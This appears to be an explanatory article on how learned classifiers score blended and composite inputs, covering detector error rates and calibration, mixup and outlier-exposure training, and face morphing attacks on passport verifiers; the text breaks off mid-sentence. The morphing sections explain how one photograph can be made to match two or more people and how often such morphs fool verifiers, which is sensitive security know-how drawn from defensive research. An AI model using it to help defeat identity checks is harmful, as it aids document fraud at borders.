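# How learned classifiers score blended and composite inputs

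## What a classifier's score does and does not say about origin

A morph is a face photograph that blends two or more people. If a passport office prints one on a passport, each of those people may be able to travel on it. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain why in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A border guard sees that the photograph resembles the traveller, and face recognition software compares it with a live picture and computes a similarity high enough to let the traveller through. The resemblance is real, but the similarity score does not show that the photograph resembles someone else just as well.

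A composite input contains material from two or more sources. Examples are a speech recording with a few synthetic words, a photograph with one generated region, and a text written by a person and a language model. The provenance of an input is its true origin, meaning which sources contributed which parts and by what process. All three examples raise the question of how much we can infer about provenance from a learned system's score.

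### From input to score to decision

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. For each new input it computes a score, such as a probability or a similarity. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes, for example from rejection to acceptance. A verifier decides whether an input belongs to a claimed person or source. A detector is a classifier trained to tell genuine inputs from manipulated or generated ones. At an automated border gate, a verifier compares the traveller with the passport photograph, and a detector, if the gate has one, checks for signs of morphing.

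Most of these systems first turn the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network uses to represent it. A classifier or detector usually computes its score from that one embedding, in a final layer that is also trained. A verifier compares two embeddings, one for the new input and one for the reference, typically by distance or angle. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* describes a similar sequence for a mobile phone. At enrolment the phone stores a mathematical representation of its owner's face or finger. Later it computes another from a new sample and unlocks if the similarity between the two exceeds the threshold.

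An embedding keeps what helped with the training task and may lose the rest. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) train a network to tell 41 speech generators apart, then compare the embeddings of two clips to judge whether the same generator produced both. A network trained to tell speakers apart would arrange those clips differently, because a good imitation of a voice should be close to that voice. The same two clips, with the same origins, can therefore be close in one system and distant in another.

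NIST defines a match as a decision that two samples "are from the same source", and the only alternative is a non-match. A morph has at least two sources, so neither verdict describes it. Ngan and Grother note that a similarity score between the normal same-person and different-person ranges can indicate a morph. But ageing, injury, surgery or a poor image can also lower a same-person score, so an investigator can't determine the cause from the score.

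A detector can also do well in testing by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property its builders want it to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan.

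### The error rates, worked through one table

The table shows invented counts for a detector and a verifier, each with a threshold of 0.5. A high detector score means suspected manipulation, and a high verifier score means strong resemblance. Every column adds up to 1,000.

| Score | Detector: genuine photographs | Detector: composites | Verifier: pairs of different people | Verifier: composite against one of its contributors |
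|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| 0.1 to below 0.3 | 80 | 300 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.3 to below 0.5 | 15 | 400 | 9 | 230 |
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 200 | 1 | 700 |

The miss rate is the share of composite or fake inputs that a detector passes as genuine. Here 800 of the 1,000 composites score below 0.5, so the miss rate is 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that a detector flags, here 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Honest applicants experience only the false alarms, so an operator who heard only from them would think the system excellent.

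The classifier ranks the photographs well. A randomly chosen composite scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine photograph about 92% of the time, counting a pair in the same score band as half a success. Detection papers often report this probability as the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it doesn't show how well the classifier performs at the one an operator uses.

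At a lower threshold of 0.1, the detector misses 100 composites and flags 100 genuine photographs. Its miss rate and false alarm rate are then both 10%. The rate at which the two are equal is called the equal error rate (EER). So the same detector has an AUC of 0.92, an EER of 10% and, at its fixed threshold, a miss rate of 80%.

Lowering the threshold catches more composites but also flags more honest applicants. Suppose a passport office receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 contain composites. (This proportion is also invented; Ngan and Grother say that the real prevalence of morphs is unknown.) At a threshold of 0.5, the office catches 20 composites, misses 80, and investigates about 500 honest applicants. At 0.1, it catches 90, misses 10, and investigates almost 10,000. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency with a low estimated risk and a small review team might set a high threshold,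 and that a higher risk may justify a lower one.

The verifier's error rate has to be measured separately. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that a verifier accepts, here 0.1%. It excludes the composites in the last column, so it would stay at 0.1% even if the verifier accepted all 1,000 of them instead of 700. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* includes a definition that counts only "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own biometrics against someone else's record without trying to imitate them. *A Tale of Two Errors* likewise warns that the usual trade-off between errors assumes that people are representing themselves.

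Real detectors show the same gap between ranking and decisions, at least on wholly generated images. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 42 generators. On the hardest part of the set, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of generated images at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below that. Another flagged more than half of the real images at the same threshold. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an image detector with an AUC of 0.915 that finds 58% of fakes when its false alarm rate is held at 1%.

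Some of this can be fixed without retraining. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) traces many missed fakes to a learned threshold that no longer suits the test images, and recovers much of the accuracy by adjusting only the decision boundary. That adjustment cannot separate real and fake inputs whose scores overlap. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test on smartphone photographs, detectors that had appeared to raise no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 flagged more than half of the real photographs after their thresholds were refitted to modern content. Published accuracy figures can also hide the problem when the threshold is chosen using labelled evaluation data, because an operator has no such labels for new inputs. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) computes accuracy at the threshold that best separates the two classes in its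 evaluation data, and therefore does not treat accuracy as a primary measure.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In the example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. This match is an average over many inputs, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) stresses that a calibrated score can still be far from the true probability. A classifier calibrated on a mixed test set may therefore be miscalibrated on the composites in it, so a score of 0.4 for a composite does not necessarily mean a 40% chance of manipulation.

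The detector in the worked example is badly calibrated on its own test. Of the 415 test photographs that score between 0.3 and 0.5, 400 (96%) are composites. Among the passport office's applications, the same band would hold about 40 composites and 1,500 genuine photographs, so fewer than 3% would be composites. The correct interpretation of a score depends on how common composites are, which the operator may not know.

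### Blends, splices and jointly revised works

A blend averages its sources, so no part belongs to one source alone. In a face morph, for example, both faces can contribute to the same patch of cheek. A splice joins parts that each come from one source, such as a real recording with a synthetic word inserted. Negroni and colleagues describe a spliced track as a patchwork of segments from different sources.

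A detector could report which part of a splice is manipulated, which is called localisation, instead of giving one verdict for the whole input. This isn't possible for a pure blend, which has no untouched part to compare with a manipulated one. But the foreign part of a splice may be very short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, expect detectors that pool evidence over a whole recording to have trouble with such segments, which have little effect on the final score.

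Jointly revised works, mostly texts, don't fit neatly as either blends or splices. For example, a person may draft a paragraph and a language model polish it, or the other way round. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compare a human draft with its machine-edited version and sort the words of the edited version into those kept from the draft, those that replace a word in the draft, and those that are new. The kept and new words look like a splice. A replacement is closer to a blend, because the model chose the word but the person may have supplied the idea. The model's deletions can't be labelled because they leave no word in the edited version.

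### What "genuine" means in each task

For a verifier, a genuine input is one that comes from the right person. For a detector of edited recordings, it is an unedited recording, and for a detector of machine-written text, it is text written by a human. NIST's *Glossary* defines authenticity as "the property that data originated from its purported source", but does not specify what the purported source is.

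An input can be genuine in one sense and not in another. An untouched photograph of the wrong traveller is a genuine photograph but fails an identity check. A retouched portrait of the right traveller may pass the check even though it has been edited. A new sentence assembled from a speaker's real recordings contains no synthetic speech, so a synthetic-speech detector that passes it has made no error on its own task, although the speaker never said the sentence. An unedited recording of a person reading a machine-written speech is a genuine recording, but no human wrote the words. A report that a system accepted an input as genuine therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these properties the system's training labels described.

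### Labelling a composite's provenance

The simplest approach gives the whole input one label. Zhang and colleagues label a recording "spoof" if even one short frame is synthetic. This rule is sensible for raising an alarm, but it puts a recording with one synthetic word in the same class as an entirely synthetic one, and doesn't show where the synthetic audio is or how much there is. More classes help only somewhat. Bao and colleagues describe an earlier system, RACE, that sorts texts into four classes by who created and who edited them, but it doesn't show which words came from whom.

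Labeling each part of an input shows where the synthetic material is, but it requires deciding how large a part should be. Zhang and colleagues label the same recordings at several segment lengths, counting a segment as "spoof" if any of it is synthetic. In their evaluation set, 38% of the 20-millisecond segments are labeled "spoof", compared with 71% of the 640-millisecond segments and 90% of whole recordings.

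Part labels also don't suit blends, because no part of a blend has a single source. They usually require a record of how the input was made. *LLMTrace* (2025), a corpus that includes machine-written texts with human edits, derives its boundaries by comparing the edited text with the machine original character by character, which someone who has only the final text cannot do.

A third option is to record each contributor's share. This suits blends, such as a morph that might be described as half one person and half another. It also works for splices, where Zhang and colleagues divide the duration of the generated segments by the duration of the whole recording. But a share doesn't show where each contribution is or how important it is. A synthetic "not" lasting a fifth of a second makes up 2% of a ten-second recording and can reverse its meaning.

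When a model revises a person's text, a single figure for the machine's share also combines how many words changed with how much they changed. Bao and colleagues define the overall magnitude of machine editing as S = Q × M, where Q is the proportion of words affected and M is the average size of the change to those words, from 0 to 1. Lightly adjusting 80% of the words (M = 0.25) gives S = 0.20, and so does heavily rewriting 25% of them (M = 0.8). The first text may be the person's argument with smoother wording, while the second may contain a paragraph the person never thought of.

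## Image classifiers shown a blend of two classes

The simplest composite to study is a blend of two photographs shown to a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and its input is a pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph, weighted 60%, and a dog photograph, weighted 40%. A person might say the picture shows both animals, but the classifier can only divide its score between "cat" and "dog".

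It does this with a function called softmax. For each class k the network computes a raw score zₖ, or logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax computes each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials for all the classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a classifier with only two animal classes can't give both a high probability when an image shows both animals, or both a low probability when it shows neither. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 10 give 50% each, and so do logits of −10 and −10, so an image with strong evidence for both classes can get the same probabilities as an image with no evidence for either.

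With two classes, A and B, the confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = z_A − z_B is A's lead. Suppose the lead falls linearly from +10 for a pure A image to −10 for a pure B image as the share of B in the blend increases.

| Share of A in the blend | Lead of A | Confidence in A | Lead at which confidence would equal the share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | +2 | 88% | +0.41 |
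| 70% | +4 | 98% | +0.85 |
| 90% | +8 | 99.97% | +2.20 |
| 100% | +10 | 99.995% | no finite lead |

In this example, the classifier gives 88% confidence for a 60/40 blend and 98% for a 70/30 blend, which would look like a clear case on an ordinary photograph. Its confidence falls below 90% only when class A makes up between about 39% and 61% of the blend.

The straight line is an assumption, and deep networks aren't linear functions of their pixels. The lead could stay near +10 until the blend is half B and then drop sharply, or a third class could score highest near the midpoint. The example shows only that softmax can turn a modest lead into near certainty.

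### Training on blends

Mixup, a training method from 2017, adds blends to the training data. It picks two training images x₁ and x₂ at random and mixes both the images and their labels y₁ and y₂ with the same weight λ:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

A label here is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so the 60/40 blend of a cat and a dog gets 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The method draws a new weight λ for each blend from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. When α is small, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so most blends are almost entirely one image. When α is 1, every weight is equally likely, and when α is large, most blends are close to half and half.

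CutMix pastes a region of one image onto the other, rather than blending the two as mixup does, and sets the label weights by area. With either method, the label may not match what the picture shows, a problem that *RankMixup* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2023) stresses. For example, a region pasted from a dog photograph may contain only grass and still add to the label's share for "dog".

Both methods are meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers mostly test them on those. Much of the evidence about mixup and confidence is therefore only indirect for blends.

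Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, measured how mixup affects calibration. They used expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping test predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained without mixup had an error of 2.3%. Mixup with α = 0.4 reduced it to 1.9%, but mixup with α = 1 raised it to 10%, although accuracy was about 96% in both cases. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

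In another experiment, the images were mixed but each blend was given the full label of the nearer class. The calibration benefit disappeared, so training on blended images improved calibration only when the labels were mixed too.

The same study also tested inputs far from the training data. After training on a ten-class collection, the mixup network gave lower confidence than a plain one to photographs of unfamiliar classes and to random noise. When confidence was used to detect such inputs, the mixup network had an AUC of 0.83 for the unfamiliar photographs and 0.96 for noise, against 0.81 and 0.73 for the plain network. Noise is the less realistic test, and the small gain on photographs didn't appear in every study. Noh and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and mixup reached an AUC of 0.82, against 0.87 for a plain network with rescaled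 logits. With house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the figures were 0.80 and 0.92.

*Infinite Class Mixup* (Mensink and Mettes, 2023) includes a test on blends themselves. Mensink and Mettes object that mixup sets targets for the probabilities and only indirectly affects the underlying scores. The last column of the table above shows how the two differ. For confidence to rise linearly with the share of A, the lead has to follow a curve that becomes infinitely steep at the ends. Their alternative gives every blend its own target class, whose weights in the network's final layer mix the two original classes' weights in the same proportions as the blend.

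The test used one image from each CIFAR-100 class, blended in all pairs in steps of 10%. The resulting 99,000 images were fed to networks trained with ordinary mixup and networks trained with the new method. The measure of confidence was the squared length of the network's internal representation. With ordinary mixup, blends and unmixed images had similar averages. With the new method, unmixed images had clearly higher values, and the difference between the two classes' scores followed the mixing ratio more closely. This measure isn't the softmax probability, since a long representation can still support two classes equally. The test therefore shows that training on blends doesn't automatically separate them from unmixed images on this measure, but it doesn't show that mixup networks are 98% sure about blends.

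### When mixup makes confidence worse

Later work found calibration errors much larger than the improvements reported in 2019. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a mixup network with 95.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 14%. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a network that is right 95.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.4 percentage points on average. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) finds that confidence drops rapidly as α grows, and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes mixup's calibration as highly sensitive to α.

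Thulasidasan and colleagues had already seen this at α = 1 and suggested a cause. A blend can land close to a real image of some class while carrying a different, mixed label, so the network gets conflicting labels for nearly identical inputs. This problem, known as manifold intrusion, becomes more likely as blends move further from the originals.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, chosen on held-out data after training. It can correct confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, but it can't correct confidence on blends without also changing it on pure images. In the worked example, dividing by 5 reduces the lead for a 60/40 blend from 2 to 0.4, which gives 60% confidence. But it also reduces the lead for a pure A image from 10 to 2, which leaves the classifier only 88% confident about that image.

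Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared networks after this kind of repair. They found that mixup usually makes a network "less calibratable" than plain training, so that its advantage can turn into a disadvantage once both networks have been rescaled. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms the observation in its own experiments. The figures from Noh and colleagues include one such reversal and one exception, both with the same network design:

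| Calibration error | Plain training | Mixup |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, before rescaling | 3.75% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-10, after rescaling | 0.97% | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100, before rescaling | 13.59% | 8.68% |
| CIFAR-100, after rescaling | 2.93% | 2.14% |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) prove in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* that mixup improves calibration in high-dimensional settings. The proof doesn't settle whether mixup helps a particular network. In the CIFAR-10 rows, mixup improved the same network's calibration before rescaling but worsened it after, which shows how findings for and against mixup can both be right. For anyone who plans to rescale, the relevant comparison is between the rescaled versions.

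Some proposed remedies change what the network learns from a blend. Noh and colleagues drop the mixed label as a target and require only that the network be more confident in an unmixed image than in a blend, and more confident in a blend with 80% of one image than in a blend with 60%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this reduced the calibration error to 3.9%, compared with 7.1% for mixup and 9.1% for plain training, but accuracy was about one point lower than with mixup. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the images. It argues that pixel blends look like nothing a camera would produce, so what a network learns about confidence from them carries over poorly to real photographs. Its own training images mix the meanings of two classes while keeping the objects whole.

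### Training confidence to fall towards outside data

Mixup blends known classes with each other. A classifier in use will also receive inputs that belong to none of its known classes, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. These are hardest to detect when they closely resemble the known classes, as when a bird classifier receives an image of a new species.

An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, uses a large set of unrelated photographs to train the network to assign similar probabilities to all the known classes when shown such images. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found that this helps with images clearly unlike the known classes but hardly helps with images from closely related classes. They attribute this to the network's representation, where the unrelated photographs lie far from the known classes, while many of the closely related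 images lie next to or among the known classes.

Their solution, MixOE, fills the space between with blends. It mixes a known image x with an outside image, using either mixup or CutMix, and gives the mixture the label

y_mix = λy + (1 − λ)U

where U assigns the same probability, 1/K, to each of the K known classes. The target confidence is therefore λ + (1 − λ)/K. With 150 classes it is 100% for a pure known image, about 50% for an even mixture, and 0.7% for a pure outside image. The full training loss is

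E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + β E[ℓ(f(x_mix), y_mix)]

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, ℓ is cross-entropy (a penalty for the mismatch between prediction and label), E is the average over the data, and β is the weight given to the mixtures. If λ is always 0, the method reduces to Outlier Exposure.

The experiments used four image collections, one each of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each, the researchers withheld some classes from training and used them as the unfamiliar inputs. They also removed 491,000 images of these four subjects from the outside training data, to keep examples of the withheld classes out of training. The table gives the percentage of images from withheld classes that each method detected when the threshold let 95% of known images through, averaged over three choices of withheld classes.

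| Collection | Plain training | Outlier Exposure | MixOE with mixup | MixOE with CutMix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 | 68.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

MixOE is the best method in every row, and it raised accuracy on the known classes by about one percentage point. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, it still missed 73% of the images of new bird species, which is too many to rely on it. It did far better on obviously foreign images. The CutMix version of the bird classifier detected about 92% of aircraft, cars and butterflies, though plain Outlier Exposure detected 98%.

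Mixing known classes only with each other gave smaller gains on the withheld classes. Simply adding mixup's loss to the Outlier Exposure loss lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to manifold intrusion, since the two losses can train the classifier toward very different confidence levels on similar inputs.

MixOE uses blends during training to stand in for unfamiliar classes. The test inputs were all unmixed photographs, so the detection rates don't measure how well the method would flag a blend.

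*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) moves the mixing from pixels to logits. The network processes the known image and the outside image separately, and the method mixes the two lists of logits and trains the result towards the MixOE label. A second loss term penalises the distance between these mixed logits and the network's logits for the pixel blend. This term trains the network towards the straight line that the worked example had to assume, at least between known and outside images.

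The second term was essential. With α = 1 on the bird collection, mixing logits without it missed 12.8% of outside images at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 3.5% for ordinary MixOE. Adding the term reduced the miss rate to 0.8% on birds and to zero on aircraft. However, accuracy on birds was lower than with MixOE, at 81.5% compared with 84.9%. Shinohara and colleagues observe that the term pushes the logits of outside images towards zero and shrinks logits overall, which can make known classes harder to distinguish.

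These miss rates can't be compared with those in the table. Both papers describe a test on withheld classes, but ordinary MixOE misses 73% of new species in the earlier bird experiment and 3.5% of outside images in the later one. A gap that large probably reflects different test data more than better training, so miss rates are only comparable within each paper.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

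Some composites are unfamiliar only in how their parts fit together. For example, a cup with its handle on the inside has a normal handle and a normal body. A detector that summarises the whole image may fail to detect the oddity, and one that checks small patches separately will classify each patch as normal.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present CoOD, a method that checks the parts and their arrangement separately and needs no new training. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, then helps locate those parts in the picture. One score is the probability of the class multiplied by the average quality of the match between the located parts and their descriptions, so it falls when a part looks wrong.

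The other score concerns the layout. The method picks a few key points on each part and pairs them with similar points in stored training images of the class. It then shifts, stretches or rotates one layout to fit the other as closely as possible. Any remaining misalignment lowers the score, as does poor resemblance between the paired points. The final result is a weighted sum of the two scores.

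CoOD was tested on generated images of objects with a part in an impossible position. It separated them from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.94. Most of the other detectors scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing, and the best of them reached 0.76. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, CoOD still missed 46% of these objects.

The generated pictures may also differ from photographs in style, which could explain some of the separation. Most other detectors did poorly, which suggests that style alone didn't make the task easy. Still, on a second test, which used existing ImageNet classes with similar parts in different arrangements, CoOD's AUC was only 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the best other detector. CoOD is also slow, processing 1.5 images per second compared with 89 for a simple CLIP detector.

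An image can have oddly arranged parts without being a splice. The cup with the handle on the inside, for example, came whole from one generator. A splice with every part in its usual place, such as a photograph of a car with another car's door, might show no misalignment for the layout score to measure.

### What low confidence leaves out

Low confidence can be a reason to send an image to a person for review, but it doesn't show whether the image is a blend. Blur, an unfamiliar object or an unedited photo of two animals side by side can produce the same probabilities.

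Even a network that reproduced its mixup labels perfectly would output only the classes in a blend and the share of each. An output of 60% cat and 40% dog would fit any cat photograph blended with any dog photograph in those proportions. A MixOE label contains even less information, because it spreads the share of the image from outside the known classes equally over those classes. A bird blended half and half with a car therefore has the same label as the same bird blended equally with a chair.

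Blending two images of the same class does not change the label. If both images show cats, then y₁ = y₂ and the mixed label is λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₁ = y₁. Mixup therefore trains the network to classify a blend of two different cats as "cat" with 100% confidence.

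## Face photographs that match two people

A face verifier compares a passport photograph with one live picture at a time, so it will accept either contributor if the photograph is a morph that resembles both closely enough.

Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni demonstrated in *The Magic Passport* (2014) that one passport photograph can match two people. An accomplice applies for a passport with a morph, a photograph that blends his face with a criminal's, and the criminal then uses the passport at an automated gate. Their test used 12 morphs and two commercial verifiers, according to *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024), while later studies used thousands of morphs. Criminals have since used the method. Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases, in which a professional service supplied Slovenian passports to Albanians who wanted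 to travel to Canada, according to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*.

### Halfway between two embeddings

Many face verifiers scale every embedding to length 1 and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two different people it is usually close to 0. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) reports an average of 0.015 between different people in each of two collections of real photographs. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.88 in the collection taken under controlled conditions and 0.69 in the other, where expression and lighting varied more. The threshold has to lie between the scores for different people and the scores for the same person,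 and a morph's score can fall in that range too.

Let a and b be the embeddings of the two contributors' photographs, with an angle θ between them. The embedding halfway between them is their sum, rescaled to length 1:

m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖

Its similarity to each contributor is

a · m = b · m = √((1 + a · b) / 2) = cos(θ/2)

If two people's embeddings are at right angles, a · b is 0 and the blend's similarity to each is 1/√2, or about 0.707. With an illustrative threshold of 0.35, both people pass with about twice the similarity they need. They would still pass at any angle up to about 139 degrees, so they don't have to look alike for the verifier to accept them, although a human official might require a resemblance.

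The same calculation works for more people. If k embeddings are at right angles to each other, their sum has length √k, and its similarity to each of them is 1/√k. This is 0.58 for three people, 0.50 for four, 0.354 for eight and 0.333 for nine. At a threshold of 0.35, one embedding could therefore match eight unrelated people. The verifier's false match rate could still be very low, because it leaves out morphs.

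Real thresholds can be stricter. Apila derived thresholds between 0.49 and 0.73 for one small verifier, depending on the data and the target. At a threshold of 0.725, the midpoint of two perpendicular embeddings narrowly fails to match them, but it would pass if the two embeddings had a similarity of just 0.06 to each other.

The traveller also presents a new live picture, not the photograph that went into the morph. Suppose the live picture has a similarity of 0.88 to the source photograph, and the difference between them is unrelated to the other contributor. Its similarity to the midpoint is then 0.88 × 0.707 = 0.62. If its similarity to the source photograph is only 0.69, its similarity to the midpoint falls to 0.49. A threshold of 0.725 would reject the morph in both cases, but it would also reject the genuine pair at 0.69.

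### From an embedding to a photograph

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a photograph with the midpoint embedding exists. A network turns images into embeddings, and it may not map any convincing face to a given point.

In *Worst-Case Morphs*, Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) tested how close an image's embedding can get to the midpoint between two people's embeddings. They call the midpoint the worst case because any move towards one person lowers the similarity to the other. They trained a network to generate images that look to a human like one of the two people but have embeddings near the midpoint according to one verifier, MobileFaceNet. For comparison, they made two conventional kinds of morph from the same 506 pairs of similar people. Landmark morphs align features such as the eyes and mouth and average the pixels, while generator morphs mix the two faces inside an image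 generator.

The table gives the percentage of morphs that each verifier accepted as both people, with thresholds that kept the false match rate below 0.1%.

| Verifier | Landmark morphs | Generator morphs | Midpoint images | Midpoint images, individually refined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileFaceNet (used in training) | 97.3 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| ArcFace (not used) | 85.4 | 66.3 | 47.9 | 61.1 |
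| VGG16 (not used) | 63.0 | 65.0 | 33.6 | 43.1 |

The theoretical worst case was nearly achievable for MobileFaceNet. The other two verifiers accepted fewer of the midpoint images than of the landmark morphs. Each verifier embeds faces differently, so an image halfway between two people in one isn't necessarily halfway in another. Each verifier would have accepted all the true midpoints in its own embeddings. An attacker without access to the verifier is therefore likely to fall short of the geometric limit, but landmark morphs, which don't require that access, still succeeded 63% to 97% of the time.

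A morph can also look convincing and match neither person. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues, 2020) tested faces mixed inside the generator StyleGAN 2. These morphs had no visible flaws, but the verifier FaceNet accepted only 5.9% of them, compared with 83.3% of landmark morphs, which had visible ghosting. A follow-up paper, *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the mixed face is effectively a third person, whereas a landmark morph keeps pixels from both contributors. When the researchers also optimised the generated image to preserve both identities, FaceNet's acceptance rate rose to 47.2%.

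A morph can be just as effective after it is printed and scanned, as happens when an applicant submits a paper photograph. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) tested four recent verifiers and found that the success rate for one type of landmark morph was 96.2% before printing and 97.2% after scanning. A possible explanation is that printing and scanning smooth away fine blending traces but leave the coarser facial structure that verifiers use.

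### Counting accepted morphs

The usual measure of success is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that a verifier accepts as every contributor. For a morph of two people, this depends on the lower of the two similarities. If s₁ and s₂ are a morph's similarities to live pictures of its contributors, then at threshold τ

MMPMR(τ) = share of morphs with min(s₁, s₂) > τ

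Apila instead reports two rates. The nearer match passing rate is the share of morphs accepted as the contributor they resemble more, and the farther match passing rate is the share accepted as the one they resemble less. A morph that passes as the farther contributor must also pass as the nearer one, so with one picture per person the farther rate equals the MMPMR.

Take five invented morphs:

| Morph | Similarity to person A | Similarity to person B |
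|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 0.35, morphs 1 to 4 each match at least one person, so the nearer rate is 80%. Morph 3 doesn't match person B, so the farther rate and the MMPMR are both 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.45 cuts the MMPMR to 20%, because only morph 1 still matches both people, but the nearer rate stays at 80% and so shows none of the improvement.

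With several live pictures per person, the result depends on what counts as success. Suppose a verifier accepts a morph against three of four pictures of person A and one of four pictures of person B. *Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks* (Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2024) uses two versions of the MMPMR. The MinMax version uses each person's best picture, so it counts this morph as a full success. The ProdAvg version multiplies the two people's acceptance rates, ¾ × ¼, and counts it as 0.19 of a success. Ibsen and colleagues describe a stricter measure that requires every attempt by every contributor to succeed, so it counts this morph as a failure.

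An attacker may also not know which verifier a border gate uses. The international standard *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (ISO/IEC 20059:2025) defines a measure called Morphing Attack Potential (MAP) that covers several attempts and several systems. MAP is a table in which the entry in row r and column c is the share of morphs for which at least c systems accept at least r pictures of each contributor.

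Suppose there are four morphs, two systems and two live pictures of each contributor. The numbers below show how many of the less successful contributor's two pictures each system accepts.

| Morph | System X | System Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give the following MAP table:

| Accepted pictures of each contributor | At least one system | Both systems |
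|---|---:|---:|
| At least one | 75% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 25% |

The top left entry includes morphs 1, 2 and 3, which each fool at least one system at least once. The bottom right entry includes only morph 1, which fools both systems every time. *Arc2Morph* (2026) explains that the success of morphs counted in the rightmost columns depends least on the choice of system. *StableMorph* (2025) has four columns in its MAP table because it uses four verifiers.

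MAP was designed to compare morphing methods, while a buyer usually wants to compare verifiers. The standard notes that it is not a security evaluation. A MAP table also doesn't show how many honest travellers the systems reject, and it would contain only zeros if every system tested rejected everyone.

### NIST's measurements

*FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing evaluation, plots each verifier's MMPMR against its false rejection rate, which NIST calls the false non-match rate. This is the share of comparisons between two ordinary photographs of the same person that the verifier rejects. NIST sets each verifier's threshold so that its false match rate is one in 10,000. NIST last updated the summary in January 2026.

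Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, picked out four verifiers from an earlier version of this plot:

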